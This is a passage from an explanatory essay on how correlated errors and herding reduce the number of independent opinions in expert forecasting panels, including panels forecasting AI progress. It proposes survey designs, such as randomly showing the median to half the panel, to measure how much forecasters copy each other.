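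Kishor argues that the forecasters were following published data that were wrong. In early 1997 official figures put productivity growth over the previous ten years at 0.7 percent a year, and the first estimate for 1996 was 0.8 percent. Years of corrections, including a decision to count software as investment, raised the 1996 figure to 2.7 percent. The data also misled the Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress. It raised its ten-year projection from 1.15 to 2.7 percent between 1997 and 2001. Because everyone used the same statistics, all of this could have happened without any forecaster copying another.

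The panel then raised its forecast to 2.5 percent by 2004, just as growth was slowing. The errors in the table have opposite signs, which suggests that the panel was late in both directions rather than persistently pessimistic about technology. It may be late again with AI. The panel lowered its forecast to 1.3 percent in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, and the median started to rise only a year later. Kishor thinks that 1.8 percent is probably too low if AI delivers even half of what its proponents expect, but the forecast can't be checked until 2036.

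Kishor also checks whether a panel's forecasts of related quantities fit together, which can be done before any outcome is known. In standard economic theory, faster productivity growth raises inflation-adjusted interest rates. The panel's long-run forecasts of the two had a correlation of −0.54 before 2010, contrary to the theory, and 0.61 since 2011. Researchers could do the same with AI surveys, for instance by checking whether panelists who raise their forecasts of AI's effect on society also raise their forecasts of its use at work.

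The productivity record is long for a survey, but it provides little independent evidence because the decades the panel was asked about overlap. Forecasts made a year apart share nine of their ten years of outcomes. If each year's growth were unrelated to the next, the seven forecasts made from 1992 to 1998 would provide about as much evidence as 1.3 independent ones, and all 25 forecasts whose decade has ended, made from 1992 to 2016, would provide about as much as 2.9.

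Forecasts of human-level AI can be checked against even fewer outcomes, because it can arrive only once. If the institute asked the same question every year until 2050, it would collect more than twenty revisions from each panelist who answered every time, but only one outcome for the whole panel.

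## Estimate how many independent opinions a panel contains

LEAP's 339 experts all miss some of the same news, so their average is less accurate than the average of 339 people whose errors are unrelated. The effective number of forecasters measures this loss as the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate as the panel's.

### Why 339 experts may count as three

Suppose N forecasters have no bias, everyone's errors have the same variance V, and any two people's errors have the same correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho). The covariance of any two people's errors is then ρV. To get the variance of the average error, add up the N variances and the N(N − 1) covariances and divide by N²:

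variance of the average error = V × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

The average of n independent forecasters would have a variance of V/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A panel of n people contains n independent opinions if ρ is 0 and one if ρ is 1. For any ρ in between, the number of independent opinions rises toward 1/ρ as the panel grows but never reaches it.

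| Panel | Correlation ρ | Effective number | Limit for any panel size, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 339 AI experts | 0.1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 339 AI experts | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 32 economic forecasters | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |

Nobody seems to have estimated a correlation for AI experts, so the values here are only illustrations. They span the range that Spiro cites as typical of human crowds.

If a typical expert misses by 10 points, the average forecast of 339 independent experts would typically miss by about 0.5 points. If the experts' errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.3, the average would typically miss by 5.5 points. At that correlation, recruiting another 339 experts would raise the effective number of independent experts from 3.31 to 3.32.

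The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. The paper mainly studied errors that jointly follow a bell curve. It found that the upper limits on precision and value "tend to be remarkably low", and that the value of each further source can fall quickly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) explains intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds very little. *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989) describes an application to US national output in which one econometric forecast was worth obtaining for the current quarter but a second wasn't.

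### Estimating the correlation

A researcher can estimate ρ from a panel's past errors. For each target, the researcher averages the squared errors and, separately, the products of each pair of panelists' errors. The estimate of ρ is the sum of the average products over all targets, divided by the sum of the average squares.

For the first target in the worked table, the errors of A, B and C were 5, 2 and 2. Their squares are 25, 4 and 4, which average 11, and their pairwise products are 10, 10 and 4, which average 8. Over all four targets, these averages add up to 34.7 for the squares and 27.7 for the products, so ρ is 27.7/34.7, or 0.80. The three forecasters therefore count as 1.16 independent opinions.

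If everyone has answered every question, the effective number can be calculated more simply, as the average squared error of the individuals divided by the average squared error of their mean forecast. Here that is 8.67 divided by 7.5, which is again 1.16.

These figures include bias. Without it, the effective number falls to 1.07, because A's and C's opposite biases, which averaging cancels, are no longer counted. Including a bias that everybody shares would instead raise ρ. The figures with bias measure how much the panel gains from averaging.

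Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that the formula holds for any panel, even one with unequal variances and correlations, if V is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by V. The effective number then compares the consensus with a typical member, not with the best one.

They estimated ρ for the Survey of Professional Forecasters from late 1968 to mid-2023. The last two columns of the table use their estimates, plus or minus two standard errors, for a panel of 32.

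| Series, one quarter ahead | ρ | Standard error | 32 forecasters count as | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Inflation | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.7 | 1.3 to 2.3 |

With correlations this high, averaging a handful of forecasters provides most of the benefit of a larger panel. Averaging five inflation forecasters instead of using one lowers the average squared error by 34 percent, and averaging fifteen lowers it by 39 percent. Diebold and colleagues conclude that adding more people helps little after the first five to ten.

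### Missing answers and too few targets

Forecasters stayed in the Survey of Professional Forecasters for 15 quarters on average, and some took part only once. Many pairs of forecasters therefore have only a few quarters in common, and a single crisis can determine the correlation calculated for a pair. Working target by target avoids this because it compares only people who faced the same quarter. Diebold and colleagues do nearly the same by simulation. For each quarter, they average the errors of randomly chosen respondents from that quarter, and they repeat the whole process 30,000 times.

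If the people who skipped a round would have given unusual answers, the remaining answers will be more alike than the full panel's would have been, and the estimate of ρ will be too high.

With few targets, the estimate depends on how large the shocks happened to be. Ana, Ben and Carla forecast 28, 35 and 39 minutes on Tuesday and the drive took 50, so the shortcut gives 1.08 opinions. If the drive had taken 35 minutes, it would give 21.7, which is absurd for three people. The estimate is still unstable with four targets, since ρ ranges from 0.67 to 0.86 depending on which target in the worked table is left out.

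A researcher should therefore publish a range with the effective number. As in the overshoot test, they can get the range by repeatedly sampling whole targets and calculating ρ for each sample. For annual targets, they should sample whole years, because *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) treats all the errors for one year as a single cluster when forecasters look at most a year ahead.

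Suppose the 339 experts had forecast three independent targets, about as many as the AI record contains, and the estimate of ρ was 0.3. If the shocks follow a bell curve, the 95 percent range for ρ would be 0.12 to 0.86, so the panel could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.2 to 8.1 independent opinions. With twelve targets, the range would still be 1.9 to 5.5 opinions.

### A low number is not evidence of copying

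A panel with an effective number of 3 need not consist of three thinkers and 336 copiers. For example, the two houses of 300 people can both have an effective number of 2. In one, half the people adopt Ana's forecast and half adopt Ben's, and Ana's errors are unrelated to Ben's. In the other, all 300 work alone, but half the variance of each person's errors comes from events that nobody could have foreseen.

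With enough targets, a researcher could tell the houses apart by checking the correlation of each pair. In the house with two camps, every correlation is 1 or 0, and in the other they are all about 0.5. Diebold and colleagues studied ten economists who forecast every quarter from 2010 to 2019. For growth, the covariance of every pair was within 10 percent of the median, so there was no sign of camps. But the covariances would be just as even if all ten leaned equally toward one published forecast.

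Some studies make the opposite mistake and treat separate answers as if their errors were independent. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that independence is a reasonable assumption for the Survey of Professional Forecasters because panelists don't know each other's predictions. But the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) lists similar training, similar models and overlapping information as reasons for highly correlated errors, and keeping predictions secret removes none of these causes.

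The correlation is higher for growth than for inflation, even though the same panel forecasts both. If copying explained this, the panelists would have to copy much more on one line of the questionnaire than on another. Diebold and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that forecasters tend to agree on growth because simple models of it are hard to beat, whereas economists use a wider variety of models for inflation.

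A high effective number of opinions doesn't show that a panel is skilled. Suppose the common shocks in a very large panel have a variance of 9 and the individual errors a variance of 1. The correlation between forecasters' errors, ρ, is then 0.9, and the panel counts as 1.1 independent opinions. If each forecaster adds an independent random error with a variance of 8, ρ falls to 0.5 and the panel counts as 2. The added errors cancel in the average, so the consensus is almost exactly as accurate as before.

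The effective number of independent opinions limits how much agreement among experts should reassure us. If 339 experts count as three, their average deserves about as much trust as the average of three equally good experts with unrelated errors, whatever made the 339 experts' errors alike.

### Improving the average

If some forecasters' errors are more alike than others', a weighted average can in theory beat a simple one. If one forecaster has a typical error of 1, another has a typical error of 1.5, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the best average gives the weaker forecaster a weight of 7 percent. If the correlation is 0.8, the best weight is −24 percent, which moves the average away from that person's forecast. A modest mistake in estimating the correlation can therefore badly distort the weights. In the literature that Clemen reviews, ignoring estimated correlations when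 choosing weights usually worked better, especially with fewer than 30 observations. If all variances and correlations are equal, the simple average is the best one.

The correction by Liu and Vasnev, which adds about half of the consensus's last error to its next forecast, relies on a different correlation, the one between the consensus's own errors in successive quarters:

corrected forecast = consensus + g × last error of the consensus

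The best value of g is the correlation between consecutive errors. Liu and Vasnev illustrate the method with two models that forecast monthly airline traffic in 1953. Averaging their forecasts gave a squared error 20 percent lower than the better model's, and the correction cut it by another 31 percent.

For the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the gain depends on when the last error becomes known. A panelist forecasting the next quarter doesn't yet know the current quarter's outcome. The table shows how the typical error changes with g = 0.5, excluding the pandemic years 2020 to 2022.

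| Series, one quarter ahead | Using the current quarter's outcome, which nobody knows yet | Using the panel's own estimate of the current quarter | Using the latest published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −14% | −5% | +6% |
| GDP growth | −15% | +5% | +10% |
| Industrial production | −15% | +4% | +9% |
| Consumer prices | 0% | +2% | +15% |

Most of these large gains are therefore unavailable at the time of forecasting. With only published outcomes, even the best choice of g improved the unemployment forecasts by about 1 percent and the other forecasts hardly at all. When Liu and Vasnev included the pandemic, the correction made the unemployment forecasts 16 percent worse, even with the current quarter's outcome, because it carried one very large error into the next forecast.

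The correction needs a series that the panel forecasts repeatedly, a recent outcome, and errors that stay persistent. In a simulation where the errors became much less persistent halfway through, the correction raised the average squared error by 11 percent after the change.

AI panels can't yet supply these things. LEAP has rarely repeated a question, and three years of annual forecasts would give only three errors per series, or two pairs of successive errors from which to estimate g. If the institute asked every January about that December, panelists would know the previous year's outcome, but the error would come from a forecast made almost a year ahead. For economic forecasts made that far ahead, the correction brought an improvement of only 1 to 3 percent outside the pandemic, even with the best g.

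AI benchmarks also have a maximum score. The best FrontierMath score is already at least 19 points above LEAP's median expert forecast for 2030, and adding half of that error to a new forecast of 95 percent would give a score above 100 percent. Revenue and working hours have more room to grow, so they are better candidates for this kind of correction.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already, as Todd says he had by the end of 2025. If most of the panel did the same, adding half of last year's error would push the consensus too high.

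## Collect forecasts so that copying can be seen

Existing surveys can rarely separate copying from shared information, because nobody controlled what the forecasters saw before they answered. The organisers of a new survey can control some of what forecasters see, and would have to decide on the steps below in roughly this order. The first step gives a result before any outcome is known.

### Ask everyone, then show the median to half

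Suppose 300 panelists forecast the best score on an AI benchmark at the end of next year without seeing each other's answers, and the median is 50 percent. The organisers then show the median to 150 panelists chosen at random and ask all 300 again. The table gives invented averages for panelists who started 20 points from the median.

| First answer | Second answer, median not shown | Second answer, median shown |
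|---|---|---|
| 70 | 66 | 62 |
| 30 | 34 | 38 |

The panelists who saw the median moved 8 points toward it, or 40 percent of the way, but the others moved 4 points toward it without seeing it, so the median caused only part of the shift. Some of the first answers contained slips that people didn't repeat, the same noise that spoiled the revision tests. The organisers should therefore compare the two groups' second answers, which were 16 points from the median among people who hadn't seen it and 12 points among people who had. Seeing the median closed a quarter of the gap, so the weight given to others is 0.25.

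News that arrives between the two answers reaches both halves, so it doesn't distort the comparison. The method compares people rather than targets, so it doesn't need 50 independent outcomes. If slips are as common as in the table, asking 300 panelists one question is enough to estimate the weight with a standard error of about 0.07.

A single weight is a simplification. In the experiments in *Crowd control*, people gave others' estimates more weight when those estimates were far from their own, though some earlier studies found that weight falls with distance. People also gave more weight to estimates higher than their own than to lower ones, so organisers should calculate the weight separately for people above and below the median.

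The earnings-forecasting experiment in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* came close to this design. In 2015 the website Estimize hid other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users. In a pilot covering 13 companies, these users saw the others' forecasts as soon as they had answered and could then revise their own. The revisions went about 53 percent of the way to the consensus. That figure is based on 104 of roughly 500 forecasts, probably the ones that people changed, so the average shift across all users would be smaller. Some of the revisions may also have been corrections of slips, which can't be separated from copying because no group revised without seeing the consensus.

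The method misses copying that happened before the survey. If Ben read a published median last month and adopted it, he will give it as his first answer and won't change it when he sees the median again. His weight would be zero, the same as that of someone who ignores other people's forecasts.

The method also can't separate herding from deference unless the organisers vary the incentive to herd. They could tell a random half of the panel that their second answers will appear under their names. If that half moves further toward the median than the other half, the extra movement is herding.

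### When seeing other answers helps

Psychologists disagree about whether people should see each other's estimates. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's answers, or neither. Either kind of information made their estimates converge and increased their confidence, but did not significantly reduce the group's error.

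In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) asked students 16 questions and let some of them discuss each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten. After discussion, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who worked alone did not improve on any. The researchers found the improvement after discussion surprising, because earlier studies had mostly favoured structured exchanges of opinion.

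Much of the conflict disappears once individual accuracy is kept apart from group accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

average squared error of individuals = squared error of their mean + variance of their estimates

On Tuesday, Ana, Ben and Carla forecast 28, 35 and 39 minutes, and the drive took 50. Their average squared error is 277, which is the mean forecast's squared error of 256 plus the variance of 21. If all three move halfway to the mean, the variance falls to 5 and their average squared error to 261, but the mean doesn't change. By the same identity, the average squared error of the individual estimates in Zurich must also have fallen, since the variance fell and the group's error didn't rise. People who discuss their reasons may also improve the mean itself.

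Seeing the consensus can even make the average forecast less accurate. In the main Estimize experiment, users who could not see the other forecasts were slightly less accurate individually than users who could, but their average was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. In the pilot, the average of the first answers was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten of the 13 companies. Estimize then hid other users' forecasts from each user until that user had answered. Its consensus had been more accurate than Wall Street's 57 percent of the time, and this rose to 64 percent in the following year.

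Later studies looked for the conditions under which influence helps. Becker and Brackbill found that it reliably improved group estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has far more influence than the rest. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and concluded that the effect depends on both the structure of the network and the estimates people start with. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found that participants influenced each other strongly even when they were anonymous, and that they did poorly on questions that many people answer confidently but wrongly.

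Experts who move toward the median may well make worse forecasts on AI benchmarks. Nearly a quarter of LEAP's experts forecast that the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 would be at least 90 percent, while the median forecast was 75. The best score was already 94 in September 2026 and can't fall, so an expert who had moved from 90 toward the median would have made a worse forecast.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed much longer discussions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. The specialists remained more pessimistic, above all about AI. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) found minimal convergence across the tournament's stages. This is evidence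 that neither group deferred strongly to the other, at least during the tournament. But many participants probably knew the other side's position before they started, and their first answers may already have allowed for it.

### Ask what each person expects others to say

The second step is to ask each panelist, right after their first answer, what they think the panel's average will be. A panelist who guesses an average of 20 percent when the median is 50 can't have copied the median, though they may have copied a colleague.

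Forecasters may be influenced by the consensus even when their own answers won't be published. The ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, asks about 350 German finance professionals every month whether stock markets will rise, fall or stay the same over the next six months, and publishes only the consensus. Rangvid, Schmeling and Schrimpf (2009), in *Higher-Order Beliefs Among Professional Stock Market Forecasters*, studied 453 forecasters who took part between 1991 and 2008. A forecaster was about 14 percentage points more likely to predict a rise when the previous month's consensus on the US market was one standard deviation above its mean than when it was one below. The usual chance of predicting a rise was 39 percent. The effect was stronger for younger forecasters and for those, such as portfolio managers, whose pay probably depends on beating the market.

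Reputation can't easily explain this, because outsiders never see who forecast what. Rangvid and colleagues turn instead to Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. If prices depend on what investors believe, a good forecaster must forecast those beliefs too. The published version, *What do Professional Forecasters' Stock Market Expectations Tell Us about Herding* (2013), more cautiously calls the beauty contest "a potential candidate" for the explanation.

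The ZEW never asked its forecasters what they expected the others to say, so Rangvid and colleagues used the last published consensus as a stand-in. They controlled for past returns, interest rates and several other indicators, but news that moved both the consensus and the next month's forecasts could still explain part of the result. Keynes's argument also applies poorly to AI because a benchmark score doesn't depend on what forecasters believe, though the answers to LEAP's questions about its own future votes do.

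The answers about other people can also improve the panel's average. Palley and Soll proposed this in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), and Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, gives the formula:

corrected average = 2 × average forecast − average guess about the others

Suppose everyone in a very large house expects a drive to take 35 minutes, and each person also has a private tip that deserves as much weight as that shared estimate. The tips average 45 minutes, the true length of the drive. The average forecast is then 40, because each person gives the shared 35 half the weight. Each person expects the others to do the same, so the average guess of the others' average forecast is only 37.5. The corrected average is 2 × 40 − 37.5 = 42.5, which removes half of the error.

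Rilling proposes a stronger correction, three times the average forecast minus twice the average guess, which gives exactly 45 in this example. Rilling proves that, for large crowds that fit the model, this is the strongest correction of its kind that never does worse than the plain average in expected squared error. It beat the plain average in all twelve datasets, on tasks such as guessing calories, grocery prices and basketball results. None of the datasets involved forecasts several years ahead.

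Herding weakens the correction. If all the housemates report only half of their departure from 35, and expect the others to do the same, the average forecast becomes 37.5 and the average guess about others' forecasts becomes 36.25. The stronger formula then gives 40, which is just the uncorrected average of their honest forecasts. The formula also can't correct for a shock that nobody had a tip about, because the forecasts and the guesses about others would be the same.

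### Record what each person had seen

Organisers should record the date of every answer, since forecasts made a few weeks apart around the o3 announcement differed a lot. They should also ask which published forecasts, people and articles influenced the answer. Clarke suspects that most dates for advanced AI come from about ten people, which would be easy to check if panelists named the people whose dates they had in mind.

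People don't always notice whom they are following, so where possible it is better to log what forecasters view than to ask them whom they followed. Estimize recorded which pages each user opened before forecasting. The users whose pages others viewed most were no more accurate than the rest, but when they forecast above the consensus, the final consensus tended to rise.

The organisers should ask which AI models a panelist consulted, and whether they did so before or after forming a first view. There is little evidence yet on whether forecasters who use the same model give more similar answers. Spiro's Metaculus study had no record of who had used a chatbot.

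The effect could be large. If 300 forecasters with otherwise unrelated errors each give a weight of 0.3 to the same model, whose errors are as large as theirs, their effective number falls from 300 to about 6. If they are instead split evenly among three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77, the average that Spiro found, the effective number rises only to about 7.5. To measure the real weight, organisers could show one model's answer to a random half of the panel, as with the median.

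### Repeat questions and publish the answers

The tests that rely on outcomes need about 50 independent targets, and AI alone may supply four a year. A panel that also answered four short questions every quarter on unrelated subjects, such as electricity prices, rainfall or film revenues, would collect 48 more targets in three years. However, people may copy more on subjects they know little about, so their rainfall forecasts could overstate how much AI researchers copy on AI. The panel should therefore also answer the same few near-term AI questions every year.

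The survey should release a file of individual answers so that outsiders can check the results. The ZEW's respondent codes stay the same when someone changes jobs, but the Philadelphia Fed's don't always. In a panel of well-known researchers, a reader might recognise someone from a few unusual answers and an employer, so the file should give only broad categories of profession.

| Decision | What to record | What it allows | Main cost |
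|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First answer alone | A forecast before any disclosure | A consensus without copying during the survey | None beyond an ordinary survey |
| 2. Random disclosure | A second answer from everyone, with the median shown to half | The weight people give to others | One more answer per question |
| 3. Others' views | Each person's guess of the panel's average | Who could have copied the median, and a corrected average | One more answer per question |
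| 4. Exposure | Date, sources, people and AI models consulted | Groups of panelists who share a source | Time, and imperfect memory |
| 5. Repetition | The same near-term questions, plus unrelated ones | Bias and tests for herding | Several years of work |
| 6. Release | Anonymous individual answers with lasting codes | Independent checks | Some risk to anonymity |

Asking for all of this on every question would at least triple the number of answers, and tired experts leave panels. Organizers can instead ask each panelist the extra questions on two of every ten forecasts, chosen at random. With 300 panelists answering ten forecasts each, that still gives 600 pairs of first and second answers, enough to estimate the average weight with a standard error of about 0.05.

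Dropout is most harmful when it differs between the two halves. If panelists quit because they see that they are far from the median, those who remain will seem to have moved toward it. Asking for the second answer in the same sitting reduces this risk. Hiding the consensus does not seem to discourage people from forecasting, since Estimize users who couldn't see other forecasts were more likely to submit their own.

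Panelists lose little when the median is hidden during a round, as long as they can see it once the round closes. But after they have seen it, their first answers in the next round are no longer independent of it. To keep some answers independent of earlier medians, the organisers could hold back the results of a few repeated questions, chosen at random, for a year or more. Readers would have to wait for those forecasts, and panelists would lose the chance to learn from them.
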